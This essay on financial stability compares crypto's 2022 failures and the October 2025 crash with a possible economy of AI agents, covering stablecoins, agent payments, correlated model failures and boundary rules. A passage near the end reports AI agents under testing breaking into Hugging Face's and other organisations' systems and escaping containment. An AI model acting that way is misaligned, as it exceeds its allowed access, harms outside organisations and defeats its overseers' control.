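On the evening of Friday 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, crypto prices plunged for half an hour and then partly recovered. Prices fell so fast because many traders had made large bets with little money of their own. A trader who puts up $1,000 can hold a $10,000 bet on bitcoin, and a 10 per cent fall wipes out the stake. The exchange's software closes the bet before that point so that the exchange doesn't lose money itself. Closing the bet means selling, which lowers the price and triggers the next trader's sale. Some platforms let ordinary customers bet up to 150 times their stake, so a fall of less than 1 per cent can wipe it out.

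Exchanges closed at least $19 billion of bets in this way, more than twice the previous record, set in April 2021. Garcia Ocampo and colleagues describe this sum as losses in one place and as the value of the trades in another. If it is the value of the trades, and traders had bet ten times their stakes, they would have lost about $1.9 billion of their own money. But the count is incomplete because many exchanges report only one or two such closures a second. Hyperliquid, a trading platform with complete data, accounted for half of the reported total but had held only 5 per cent of outstanding crypto futures.

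The sell-off also exposed weak points within crypto. An outage at Binance, the largest exchange, left some customers unable to close their bets. Prices on Binance diverged from those on other exchanges, and USDe, a stablecoin not backed by ordinary dollar reserves, briefly fell to 65 cents there. Customers reportedly lost $600 million because three tokens they had pledged as collateral, including USDe, lost their usual value on Binance. The exchange announced $283 million in compensation.

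In October 2025, the known losses fell on traders and crypto platforms. No large firm is known to have collapsed, and there is no sign that losses reached a bank. The best comparison is with Archegos, an investment firm that failed in 2021. Sales of its positions caused about $20 billion in losses, and roughly $10 billion of that fell on a handful of banks that had financed its bets. Institutional investors were reportedly among the biggest losers in October 2025, but little is known about who they were or whether they owed money to banks.

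This evidence is encouraging, but it covers a narrow kind of shock. Prices recovered part of the fall within hours, so no platform had to meet withdrawals for weeks while its assets kept losing value. The plunge also began at about 4:45 p.m. in New York, after the US share market had closed for the weekend, so ordinary investors had two days to learn what had happened before they could trade.

The total value of stablecoins fell by 22 per cent between April and autumn 2022, partly because TerraUSD disappeared. Crypto prices have since declined more slowly, and stablecoins were worth about $300 billion in mid-2026, the same as a year earlier, according to EFE's *El supervisor mundial alerta al G20 de la volatilidad en los bonos* (2026). Falling token prices alone therefore did not make people abandon stablecoins. But no large issuer failed during this slower decline, so it is weak evidence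 of how holders would behave if one did.

### Fewer runs, or more expensive ones?

The new rules may remove some of the reasons to run. A coin designed like TerraUSD could not meet the GENIUS Act's reserve requirements. Holders of a coin backed by cash and short-term government debt should worry less about losing their money, and monthly reports let them check the reserves. The Act does much less about failures like those of Celsius, a lender, and FTX, an exchange, because neither failed as an issuer of a dollar coin. In many countries, crypto borrowing and lending are still entirely outside financial regulation.

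Rules also differ between countries. A review of 16 jurisdictions found that 11 had completed general rules for crypto and only five had completed rules for stablecoins (Roland, 2026, *Uneven global crypto implementation poses financial stability risks, BIS says*). In a run on a coin issued jointly in several jurisdictions, holders would try to redeem it wherever the law treats them best. The ECB has warned that reserves kept in the European Union might then be too small, because they were meant to cover only the coins issued there.

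On a more pessimistic view, runs would be rarer but would do more harm. If the chance of a serious run falls from 4 to 2 per cent a year while its cost rises from $10 billion to $30 billion, the expected yearly damage rises from $400 million to $600 million. Those figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but with figures like these, safer reserves alone do not settle the question. Trust in the rules may itself encourage people and firms to use stablecoins for payments they cannot easily interrupt, such as wages.

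So far there is little sign of this in rich countries. The Financial Stability Board found that stablecoins were still little used for real-economy payments in 2025, according to ForkLog's *FSB Warns of Liquidity and Dollarisation Risks from Stablecoins*. PYMNTS, a trade publication, found that 88 per cent of businesses that receive stablecoins convert them into ordinary dollars immediately. A business that holds a coin for a few minutes loses little if the coin fails the next day, although it may need another way to get paid.

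The position is different in poorer countries. According to Ahmed and Aldasoro's bulletin, between two thirds and three quarters of dollar stablecoins are held outside the United States, mostly in emerging and developing economies. Some people there hold them because their own currency is unstable or because they cannot easily open a dollar account, so they may be using them to save rather than to trade. If an issuer froze redemptions, the US government would have less reason to rescue these holders than it had to protect the depositors of Silicon Valley Bank, and their own central bank could not print the dollars they were owed. The issuer may not know which countries its holders live in, which would make it hard to see where the damage was spreading.

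Official bodies have reached much the same verdict as in 2022. The Financial Stability Board judged crypto's effect on global finance in 2025 to be limited, despite its growing ties with traditional markets. In October 2026 it warned that a run on a stablecoin could spread through sales of reserves and withdrawals of bank deposits. The BIS said in June that today's stablecoins have structural flaws that could threaten financial stability if more people adopt them, according to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns Current Stablecoins Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026). The IMF argued in April for safer reserves, such as money held at central banks, according to iProUP. In 2022 the verdict of "limited but growing" was right about markets, but it included no warning of what would happen to Silvergate.

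A repeat of the failures of 2022, with a lender and an exchange going bankrupt and token prices falling by two thirds, would probably do little damage to banks and markets today. Banks still own little crypto, and the crash of October 2025 caused no known bank losses. Another small bank that relied on crypto deposits could fail, and fewer special rules now keep such a bank from emerging. The effects of a run on Tether are much harder to judge. In January 2026 it had $186 billion of coins in circulation, ten times as much as TerraUSD before its collapse, and no stablecoin of that size has had to repay most of its holders at once.

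## How far does the comparison with an economy of AI agents hold?

Some stablecoin payments now come from software. An AI agent that needs a piece of data can buy it for a few cents in USDC without asking a person first. Tomašev and colleagues expect purchases like this to grow into an economy of their own. Their case for designing its borders in advance rests on five claims:

1. Unless people intervene, a large agent economy will grow up by accident, with open borders to the human economy.
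2. If the borders are open, a crisis among agents can spread to people and firms.
3. A separate currency for agents would partly insulate the two economies from each other.
4. A completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses.
5. How open the borders are depends on many people's choices, and no single actor controls it.

The paper never mentions Terra, Celsius or FTX. It treats the shared ledgers behind crypto as possible infrastructure for agents and cites some work on crypto regulation, but its example of a crisis is the flash crash of 2010. It models special currencies on community currencies, which citizens or local bodies issue to support a place or a cause. Comparing an agent economy with the crypto failures of 2022 is therefore an inference that goes beyond the paper.

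The flash crash is good evidence of how fast automated trading can disturb a market, because US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. It doesn't show how trouble crosses from one market to another, because the programs were already trading in the ordinary stock market. In 2022 there was a boundary between crypto and ordinary finance, and some of the damage crossed it. But the runs on Celsius and FTX took days, so they don't show how fast trouble could spread among automated agents.

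The claim about open borders looks right so far. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) expects banks, brokers and custodians to remain central, with some agents working inside them and others trading openly. No border separates ordinary finance from an agent that prepares payments inside a bank. Tomašev and colleagues themselves note that an accidental, fully open agent economy would amount to agents taking part in the existing economy.

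For the claim about control, they cite the economist Thomas Schelling's work on choices whose results depend on what everyone else chooses. Suppose that 100 firms can each earn $10,000 a year by trading with outside agents in dollars. Each firm that does so raises every firm's expected yearly crisis losses by $200, including its own. A firm therefore gains $9,800 a year by trading with outside agents, whatever the others do. But if all 100 do it, each can expect losses of $20,000 and ends up $10,000 worse off than if none had. No firm can fix this alone, although a single firm can make it much worse, as Silvergate did when it built a payment network for an entire industry.

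### Would a separate currency have kept the losses inside?

A separate currency can insulate ordinary finance because its holders bear the loss when its price falls. Bitcoin's price fell by about three quarters between November 2021 and the end of 2022, and nobody owed its holders the difference.

Suppose agents hold 1 billion credits worth $1 each and then lose faith in the market where they spend them. If the price floats, anyone who wants to leave has to find a buyer, and the price might fall to 40 cents. The holders would be $600 million poorer, but the only dollars to move would be those buyers paid to sellers. Now suppose an issuer has promised to buy back every credit for $1 and keeps the dollars at a bank. Holders of 600 million credits can demand $600 million, which the bank has to pay out, so the separate currency does not protect the bank.

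Crypto firms in 2022 used both tokens and dollars, and the damage reached banks through the dollars. Silvergate's loans against bitcoin caused no losses that year, but its crypto customers withdrew $8.1 billion in one quarter. A separate currency therefore contained the fall in token prices but not the withdrawal of dollars. It may even have concentrated the risk in a few banks, because crypto exchanges needed banks that would hold dollars for token trading, and few were willing. Firms that pay each other in ordinary dollars can bank anywhere.

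Tomašev and colleagues recognise that exchange between currencies is a weak point. They write that rules would have to stop it from undoing the insulation, perhaps with people overseeing the exchanges. They also discuss research on community currencies that supports banning or limiting exchange, and suggest that several specialised currencies could isolate risks from one another.

Limits on exchange and a floating price would make an agent currency a good barrier, but they would also make it a poor way to pay for work. With a cap of $20 million a day, the $600 million of withdrawals would take 30 days. The bank would have time to raise the money, but a firm that needed its share for wages on Friday could not get it. With a floating price, a firm that had set aside credits for a month of computing could not know how much they would buy.

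### What do agents pay with?

Agents mostly pay in dollars. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on research with the data firm Artemis, distinguishes two kinds of purchase. An agent that books a flight for someone makes an ordinary online purchase, which suits a card. A program that buys data or computing from another program may owe only a few cents, less than the fixed fee on a card payment. Stablecoins suit these payments because a transfer on some ledgers costs a fraction of a cent.

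The best-known system for such payments is x402, which the exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed and launched in May 2025. It uses the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which engineers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used. When an agent asks a website for something, the site replies with the code, a price, a payment address and the tokens it accepts. The agent's wallet signs the payment, the ledger records it, and the site sends what the agent asked for. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), the largest category of purchase is the use of AI models, followed by data and search.

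AP2, which Google announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partners including Mastercard and American Express, provides proof that a person authorised an agent's spending, according to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*. Such proof matters most for larger purchases, where people still have a big role. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note published by the IMF, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) describe the use of agents in payments as early and limited, and say that people typically still review and complete purchases.

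Nobody has a reliable figure for how much agents spend. Counts of x402 payments differ enormously:

| Source | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, with Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million, excluding known artificial and test payments |
| FintecDaily, citing the analysis firm Chainalysis | Launch to September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million |
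| Bitquery, a blockchain data firm | August 2026 alone | – | $2.59 billion |

Bitquery found that nearly all the excess came from one program that moves USDC between ledgers and has nothing to do with agents. Without it, the August figure drops to $317 million. That is still six times Chainalysis's total since launch, so the two firms cannot be counting the same activity. Forkast reports that Artemis found about half of x402 transactions to be artificial, for example because one wallet was both buyer and seller. It puts genuine payments at $28,000 to $40,000 a day. Visa's article mistakenly describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, when its totals work out at about 14 cents.

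The adjusted figures are probably the best guide to what agents really buy. At $40,000 a day, agents would spend less in a year than Silvergate's customers moved across its network in ten minutes in 2021. Monthly volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, which also uses Artemis data.

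More than 99.99 per cent of agents' x402 spending is in USDC, according to Bitcoinist's *AI Agents Move 3.3M USDC Through Solana x402 Payments*. Agents that use x402 therefore have no currency barrier around them, and they depend on one issuer, Circle, and on the banks that hold its cash. This also qualifies the claim that no single actor controls permeability. Circle can freeze USDC at chosen addresses, so it could do much to cut off this route, although agents could still pay by card or with another coin.

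*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) points out that agents' instructions can also contain a hidden assumption that stablecoins keep their price. An agent that held 10,000 USDC and was told not to lose more than $100 a day would have lost $1,400 when USDC fell to 86 cents in March 2023. If it counted every USDC as a dollar, it would have recorded no loss and carried on trading. Using other agents as monitors may not solve this. *StableEval Arena* (2026), a test of how well agents predict whether stablecoins will keep their price, found that an agent could follow the required procedure and still miss the rare episodes of stress.

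### Crypto and agents, feature by feature

In the table below, "better" and "worse" mean better or worse insulated from the human economy than crypto was in 2022. The verdicts are inferences from that episode and from what is known about agents so far.

| Feature | Crypto in 2022 | An agent economy | Insulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1% of the world's financial assets at its peak | Very small recorded payments; no total for card purchases | Better for now |
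| What it produces | Mostly trading and loans for traders | Work for firms and households | Worse |
| Who depends on it | Investors and crypto firms | Firms that have handed tasks to agents | Worse, and more so over time |
| Speed | Runs over days | Decisions in seconds | Worse |
| Leverage | Heavy borrowing, often with weak collateral | Mostly immediate payment | Better for now |
| Similarity of participants | Similar tokens and promises | Shared models and cloud providers | Probably worse |
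| Means of payment | Own tokens, plus dollars at a few banks | Dollars by card, and dollar stablecoins | Worse against price losses |
| Public backstop | None for crypto firms; emergency protection for bank depositors | The same for bank depositors; none that can restart a service | Worse for services |

An economy of agents looks safer than crypto only in its size and leverage, and both could change quickly. Payments are also a poor measure of how much depends on agents. An agent may spend eight cents on a model to prepare an invoice for $80,000, and only the eight cents will appear in the payment data.

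Borrowing may follow if agents start to keep large balances. *AgentBank* (2026) proposes a bank that would run as a program on a shared ledger and keep agents' spending separate from the management of the pooled assets that back their money. Such a pool can suffer a run, whether its customers are people or programs, if it promises payment on demand but holds assets that take time to sell.

The Bank of England told a parliamentary committee in its 2026 *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that financial firms were not yet using agents in a way that posed systemic risk, but that the risks could rise rapidly. It has asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. Official bodies said much the same about crypto before Terra fell, and overlooked the banks that relied on crypto deposits. With agents, they may similarly overlook firms that rely on the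 agents' work.

### When the work stops

Crypto produced little that outsiders needed, but AI agents would do work for them. If the agents stopped working, that could do harm even if every bank was sound and no investor had lost money. Harm did not spread from crypto this way in 2022, because each route began with a financial loss, a withdrawal or the fear of one.

Ordinary software has already caused this kind of damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The airlines were harmed because they used CrowdStrike's software, whether or not they had invested in the company.

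A rough formula for the cost of such a halt has four parts:

lost output = output per day × share that relies on agents × share nobody can do another way × days

The United States produces roughly $80 billion of goods and services a day. Suppose that 5 per cent of this relied on agents, that people could do half of that work by hand, and that the agents stopped for three days:

$80 billion × 5% × 50% × 3 = $6 billion

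The two shares are invented, and firms would catch up on some of the work later. The more important share to track is the work that nobody could do without agents. A wholesaler that started using agents for its orders last month still has staff who can process orders themselves. After five years it may not, and the same three-day halt would cost it far more, even if it spent no more on agents than before.

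A failed AI agent may be easier to replace than a failed crypto lender. Celsius's customers could not get their coins back by going elsewhere, but a firm whose agent stops working may be able to switch to a rival's model the same day. If four suppliers share the market equally and one fails, the other three can each take on a third more work, provided they have spare computing capacity and do not depend on whatever broke.

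Crypto's lack of practical use was probably one of the main things that protected everyone else in 2022, which bears on the claim that a sealed economy would be useless. People would build an agent economy to be useful, and the links that made it useful would also spread the harm if it stopped, even if it had a separate currency.

### Faster and more alike

Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, writes that AI is moving trading and credit decisions closer to real time. During the run on Signature Bank, customers asked for $18.6 billion in one afternoon, and the bank only just borrowed the money in time. If those customers had told AI agents to move their cash whenever a bank looked weak, the requests could have arrived within minutes.

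Customers who reacted late also slowed the runs of 2022. Terra's smallest depositors started to leave days after the largest, so they lost heavily, but their delay spread out the withdrawals. If agents read the ledger equally quickly for every depositor, runs would be fairer to small depositors but faster.

Speed does the most damage when everyone moves in the same direction. In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, argue that agents built on the same model share a risk that adding more agents cannot reduce.

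For example, suppose 10,000 agents each fail on one day in a hundred. If they fail independently, about 100 are down on any given day, and almost never more than 150, so the others can cover for them. If the fault lies in a model they all share, none fail on 99 days out of 100, and all of them fail on the other day. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. Adding another 10,000 agents with the same model would not help, because they would fail on the same day.

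Agents may also copy each other. Nagaraj and Lee describe a multiplier that grows as agents defer more to their peers, and a little algebra shows how it can work. Let *b* be the share of agents that would sell a token on their own judgement, and *d* the strength of their tendency to follow others. The total share that sells, *s*, is then:

s = b + d × s, so s = b / (1 − d)

If 2 per cent would sell anyway, 4 per cent sell when *d* is 0.5 and 20 per cent sell when *d* is 0.9. Depositors behaved similarly in March 2023, when many withdrew their money from banks they expected others to leave.

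Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk, and that only reducing dependence on any single model can. Their result for irreversible harm depends partly on assuming that no review can catch the harmful action before it happens. This is reasonable for an agent that deletes the only copy of a database, but it fits large payments badly, because a person still typically approves them. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee say their model still has to be fitted to real data.

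There is some evidence that financial firms already depend on a few providers for AI. The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning* reports that the three largest cloud providers supply 73 per cent of the AI infrastructure that financial firms use. There is much less evidence on how agents behave together under stress. In the 2026 speech *Modernising money and markets*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden says that the Bank is working with other countries to simulate how trading agents could amplify stress.

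### Who could step in?

In March 2023, the US authorities could prevent depositors' losses by promising them dollars, which the government and the central bank can always supply. Officials could do the same if agents' money were stuck at a bank. But if a widely used model stopped working, a central bank could only lend to the firms that relied on it. It would have no way to get the model's work done, such as sending the firms' invoices.

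Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have nothing equivalent to bank capital. Silvergate's depositors got all their money back because shareholders' capital absorbed the bank's losses. Money set aside in advance can compensate someone for an agent's mistake, but some mistakes cannot be undone.

Governments can supervise important suppliers before they fail. A British law lets regulators oversee outside companies that the financial system relies on, once the Treasury has named them. As of April 2026 the Treasury had not yet named any, though a minister expected the first decisions that year, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

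It is also unclear who would bear the losses. Visa notes that if an agent buys the wrong thing, the blame could fall on the person who gave it the task, the platform that ran it, the company that built the model or the merchant. When agents pay other agents in a chain, there is no settled way to reverse a payment. In 2022 Celsius's customers at least knew that it owed them money. After a large failure among agents, firms unsure whether they were liable might refuse agents' business until a court decided, which would prolong the halt.

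Unlike crypto tokens, agents can try to escape containment, a difference the table doesn't cover. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an August report by the research group METR. Anthropic also disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. A boundary around an agent economy would therefore have to hold against participants that can try to break through it.

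Tomašev and colleagues treat permeability, or how open the agent economy is, as a result of human choices, including the rules for exchanging currencies. But an agent that can break into an outside system creates a link that nobody chose, and no limit on exchange would close it. The Bank of England's concerns are closer to this danger than to a run. Central Banking's *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks* reports that Breeden called the jump in agents' hacking ability her "most proximate" worry about AI and financial stability. In the same speech, quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, she said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person check every action was unlikely to be realistic.

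### Can one episode support a forecast?

Crypto's failures were a single episode, which is very weak evidence of how often something happens. Suppose someone has no idea how likely a parallel economy is to stay contained, and so treats every chance *p* from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible. After one contained episode, the probability that the true chance lies below *p* is *p*². The best estimate rises from 50 to 67 per cent, but the middle 90 per cent of the possibilities runs from 22 to 97 per cent. Even this estimate assumes that crypto and an agent economy are cases of the same kind, and they differ on most of the features in the table.

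Although 2022 is a single episode, it can test claims about how damage spreads, which takes fewer cases than estimating how often it spreads. One counterexample, Silvergate, is enough to refute the idea that a separate currency keeps a crisis contained. It does not refute the weaker claim Tomašev and colleagues make, that a separate currency would provide partial insulation. The episode also contains several smaller cases. Deposits that Silvergate owed to crypto firms brought it down, and USDC lost its dollar peg because Circle had deposits at a failed bank. In both cases the link was a bank deposit, and the evidence for that link comes from accounts and payment records rather than from the outcome.

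This reply works less well for the claim most relevant to an economy of agents, that crypto did little harm because few outsiders needed it. Other explanations also fit the calm of 2022. There was no halt in services that year, and outages at software and cloud companies are a better guide to that danger. The crypto failures could help a bank supervisor decide which deposits to watch, but they offer almost no help in estimating how long a hospital or a wholesaler could manage without its agents.

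## Which rules at the boundary would have changed the outcome?

Six days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, the economists Schoenholtz and Cecchetti (2022) argued in a Financial Times article, *Let Crypto Burn*, that governments should let crypto fail rather than regulate it. They warned that new rules would give the industry a legitimacy it had not earned and lead to calls for bailouts in the next crash.

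Cecchetti and Schoenholtz set out the argument more fully a month later on their blog, Money and Banking (2022). Their example was World of Warcraft, an online game with more than 120 million players and its own economy. No financial regulator oversees that economy, and no player expects the government to cover losses. If crypto were equally cut off, its crashes would do little harm outside it. To keep crypto isolated, they would bar banks, brokers, insurers, pension funds and clearing houses from owning it, lending against it or giving customers access to it. They also feared that lighter rules for crypto would draw business out of ordinary finance, because a technician could easily rebuild a regulated product as a crypto one.

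Cecchetti debated the question in December with Peter Conti-Brown, a scholar of financial regulation, in Brookings Institution's *Should Crypto Be Regulated by the Federal Government?* (2022). Conti-Brown replied that crypto had stopped being a closed system years before, because investors had mixed it with other bets financed with borrowed money. Cunliffe (2022), then deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in his speech *Reflections on DeFi, digital currencies and regulation* that regulators should not wait until crypto was large, because it is hard to fit rules to a business that has already become systemic. Shin (2022), in *The great crypto crisis is upon us*, thought it might be wishful to expect crypto to burn out, because a small group of enthusiasts could keep it going until financial conditions changed and the big exchanges came back.

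The two sides agreed on more than the slogan suggests. Conti-Brown also opposed a special law for crypto, and both debaters wanted prosecutors to enforce existing laws. Shin, the BIS's head of research, warned against letting crypto become entangled with ordinary finance. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether crypto's links to ordinary finance grow because governments regulate crypto or because they fail to. Later events support both views. Silvergate and Signature collected more than $40 billion of crypto deposits without a special federal regime for crypto. But since 2024, official approval has helped create new links, such as bitcoin funds that anyone can buy through a broker.

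*Addressing the risks in crypto*, a January 2023 BIS bulletin by Aquilina, Frost and Schrimpf, sorts the choices into banning crypto, containing it and regulating it like ordinary finance. Governments can combine them, for example by banning algorithmic stablecoins, supervising the firms that connect crypto to banks and isolating the rest. Bans are hard to enforce. China banned crypto activity in late 2021, yet crypto use there rose in 2022. After FTX failed, Senator Sherrod Brown, who chaired the US Senate's banking committee, did not rule out a ban but expected one to push crypto offshore, according to Fortune (2022). Containment can also fail. Even if banks may not buy tokens, a hedge fund can buy them with money borrowed from a bank, and its losses may fall on that bank.

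Most of this debate was about what banks might own or lend against, but less than three months later Silvergate closed because of what it owed its depositors. *Cryptocurrencies and decentralised finance* (Aquilina, Cornelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that banks' dependence on crypto depositors surprised many policymakers and supervisors. This section therefore tests the 2022 proposals rule by rule against what happened. The results below are inferences, since nobody tried these rules at the time.

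### Rules for banks

A cap on deposits from any one industry would have prevented Silvergate's failure, because it would have prevented most of Silvergate's business. Suppose the cap had been 20 per cent of all deposits. In September 2022 the bank had $1.4 billion of deposits from outside crypto, so:

largest crypto deposits allowed = 1.4 × 20/80 = $0.35 billion

It actually had $11.9 billion. If crypto customers had withdrawn the whole $0.35 billion, they would have taken less than a fifth of the bank's cash.

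The same cap would have done little for Signature on the day of its run. Its crypto deposits were already down to about 20 per cent of its total, and most of the withdrawal requests came from other customers. Signature had set its own limit and raised it after breaching it, so a cap needs an outside enforcer. A strict cap could also force a bank to send deposits away during a run. Suppose the cap is 20 per cent and a bank has 100 in deposits, 20 of them from crypto firms. If other customers withdraw 30, the crypto share rises to 29 per cent, and the bank must send away another 7.5 to comply. Applying the cap only to new deposits avoids this.

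The main drawback of a deposit cap is that the excluded deposits have to go somewhere else. Aquilina, Frost and Schrimpf describe a "waterbed" effect, in which pressure in one place increases activity where there is less oversight. They were writing about investors who evade a ban, and no one has directly measured whether deposit caps send customers to weaker banks. The early growth of Silvergate, a small bank that took customers few others wanted, suggests they could. A 20 per cent cap would spread $40 billion of crypto deposits safely only if banks with at least $160 billion of other deposits were willing to take them.

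After Silvergate closed, the Federal Reserve's inspector general recommended better guidance on concentrated deposits and said examiners should lower a bank's rating for future risks, even if its current profits were good. These measures are milder than a cap.

Full liquid backing would have let Silvergate meet its customers' withdrawals without a large loss. Under this rule, a bank holds cash or very short-term government debt equal to its crypto deposits. Silvergate had $1.9 billion in cash against $11.9 billion of such deposits. If it had held the other $10 billion in short-term assets instead of long-term bonds, it could have paid out the $8.1 billion that customers withdrew in the fourth quarter of 2022 without losing $751 million on bond sales. It might still have lost those customers for good, but it would have had more capital to shrink or close.

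The cost of this rule depends on interest rates. In late 2022 Silvergate earned more on cash than on its taxable bonds, so holding cash would have raised its income. But in 2021 cash earned almost nothing, so Silvergate would probably have had to charge for its accounts just when it was growing fastest. Customers might then have gone to a bank with weaker backing.

At Signature, the result depends on which customers the bank could have paid with the cash. Crypto firms still had about $16 billion on deposit there on 10 March 2023. If the bank had held that much in cash, it would have needed to borrow less than $3 billion, rather than at least $12.5 billion, to meet that afternoon's $18.6 billion of withdrawal requests. But if the rule had reserved the cash for crypto customers, who asked for only about $3.3 billion, nearly $13 billion would have sat unused while other customers went unpaid.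 Supervisors would therefore need the power to release the reserve in an emergency.

Reserves also have to be kept somewhere safe. USDC had a dollar of reserves for every coin, but part of that money was in Silicon Valley Bank. In Money and Banking's *Are stablecoins really the future of payments?*, Cecchetti and Schoenholtz report that the total value of USDC fell from $43.6 billion to $35.3 billion between 7 and 20 March 2023. They add that the GENIUS Act still lets issuers keep reserves in uninsured deposits and does not oblige regulators to make issuers hold capital against losses. In 2022 the Bank of England favoured stricter backing for widely used stablecoins, with high-quality liquid assets, possibly including money at the central bank, and capital where necessary. Keeping USDC's reserves at the central bank would have cut its link to Silicon Valley Bank. But Panetta (2022), a member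 of the ECB's executive board, warns in his speech *Crypto dominos* that such coins could draw large deposits out of banks, leaving them with less to lend.

A limit on banks' own crypto holdings would have changed almost nothing in 2022, because banks held so little. It is still worth having, because it prevents large losses and does little harm as long as few businesses need banks to own crypto. If a bank with 100 in assets and 5 in capital puts 3 into bitcoin and the price falls by three quarters, it loses 2.25, or 45 per cent of its capital. If it may hold only 2 per cent of its capital in bitcoin, it loses 1.5 per cent of its capital in the same fall. The limit does not stop a bank from depending on crypto deposits, which were nearly all of Silvergate's deposits.

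### Rules for crypto firms

Keeping customers' money separate might have made the biggest difference in November 2022. FTX could not meet withdrawals because it had used customers' money for other purposes. If it had kept that money separate, its trading affiliate Alameda could still have failed and hurt its lenders, but FTX's customers could have withdrawn everything. That might have prevented the shock that led other crypto firms to empty their accounts at Silvergate.

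A rule requiring companies to keep customers' assets separate would have helped less with Celsius. Its business was to lend or invest customers' coins, so it could not hold them in safekeeping. A regulator could have required Celsius to hold capital as a bank does, or to tell customers plainly that they were lending to the company. An exchange that keeps customers' assets separate gives up the income it could earn by lending them, so it would probably charge higher fees.

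Such a rule alone would not have stopped Bankman-Fried's fraud, because nobody was checking where customers' money was. Money and Banking (2022) pointed out that most of FTX's activity was beyond the reach of the countries with the largest financial systems. In the Brookings debate, Conti-Brown said US law was unclear even on whether regulators could have stopped the sale of FTX's token. To work, the rule needs someone outside the exchange to regularly compare what customers are owed with what the exchange holds for them.

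A public register of large loans could have reduced lending to Three Arrows. Voyager knew the size of its own loan to the fund, but may not have known how much the fund owed to others. With a register, some lenders would probably have demanded more collateral or refused to lend. The register would not have revealed the shortfall at Celsius, which came mostly from its own losses. It would not have protected Silvergate either, since the bank regularly told investors how much it held in deposits from crypto customers and grew anyway.

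Disclosing loans can also start or speed up a run, as the reaction to Voyager's disclosure suggests. Aquilina, Cornelli and colleagues cite a theoretical study of stablecoins in which more information about reserves makes runs more likely if holders think the reserves are poor or if cashing out is cheap, and less likely if holders trust the reserves or if cashing out is expensive. Voyager's customers would have gained most from learning about the loan when Voyager made it, before many of them had deposited money. As a sensible compromise, lenders could report details to a supervisor straight away, and the supervisor could publish each big borrower's total debt. Borrowers would still lose some privacy, and rivals might trade against a firm that looked overstretched.

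A wind-down plan could have reduced the confusion after the runs, though it would not have stopped any of them. The plan lists what a firm owns and owes, which assets it would sell first, and who would take over services that customers need. Some crypto firms lacked even the basic accounting and control functions needed to write one, according to Aquilina, Frost and Schrimpf. Signature would have benefited most from an accurate list of the bonds it had pledged and a rehearsed way to borrow against the rest.

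An orderly closure can still frighten people elsewhere. Silvergate repaid every depositor, but news of its closure probably added to the alarm at Silicon Valley Bank. A plan agreed with supervisors could have set the timing, for example after the close of business on a Friday. Writing and rehearsing a plan takes staff time, but it is less of a burden than the other rules.

### Would slower withdrawals have stopped the runs?

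A limit on turning crypto into dollars would have helped Silvergate little. Suppose its crypto customers could have withdrawn only 2 per cent of their September deposits a day, or about $240 million. The $8.1 billion they withdrew would then have taken 34 business days to leave. The bank would have had longer to find buyers for its bonds, but it lost money on them mainly because interest rates had risen, and they would have been worth about as little a month later.

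Delay is more useful to a bank that can borrow but needs time to arrange it. If Signature's total withdrawals on 10 March had been capped at 5 per cent of deposits, it would have paid out about $4.4 billion, less than the cash it held at the end of December. It could then have spent the weekend arranging its collateral. But the cap would also have delayed ordinary companies' payments of wages and bills. A cap on crypto customers alone would have held back at most $3.3 billion of the withdrawal requests.

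The crypto platforms did stop withdrawals, and there is some evidence that this spread fear. Voyager's customers began to leave on the day Celsius froze its accounts. They may have been reacting partly to falling token prices, so the timing is suggestive rather than conclusive. But customers who expect a freeze clearly have good reason to leave early. Someone with $10,000 in an account that pays 8 per cent gives up about $15 by withdrawing a week too soon. If a freeze would cost half the money, withdrawing is worthwhile as soon as the chance of a freeze that week exceeds:

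15 / 5,000 = 0.3 per cent

A limit that applies to everyone every day, under rules customers know in advance, should cause less alarm than a freeze that managers can impose at will. Customers would still have a reason to get in line early, though. The limit also has to be in place before a run. MakerDAO's tighter limit on swaps in March 2023 took effect too late to help much.

A seller can also avoid a limit on conversion by finding a private buyer, as USDC holders did when Circle almost stopped redeeming the coin. The limit protected Circle's bank accounts but moved the losses to people who could not wait.

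### The same rules for AI agents

Letting an agent economy fail would be much harder to defend than letting crypto fail. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz based their case for letting crypto fail on the claim that it did nothing for the real economy, and Aquilina, Frost and Schrimpf also call containment reasonable if crypto solves no practical problem. But firms would use agents for work they need done, so rules for agents have to limit the damage from a failure without stopping that work.

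Tomašev and colleagues propose some safeguards for an economy of AI agents, but most of the rules in the table are inferences from the bank and crypto failures.

| Rule | Who applies it, and where | What to measure | Who has proposed it for agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on deposits that could leave together | Bank supervisors, at banks | Share of deposits that one platform or program can move | Inference |
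| Liquid backing for agents' balances | Bank and stablecoin regulators, at banks and issuers | Cash available at any hour, against balances that agents can withdraw | Inference; stablecoin laws cover part of it |
| Limit on banks' stakes in agent platforms | Bank supervisors, at banks | Loss if the largest platform fails, as a share of capital | Inference |
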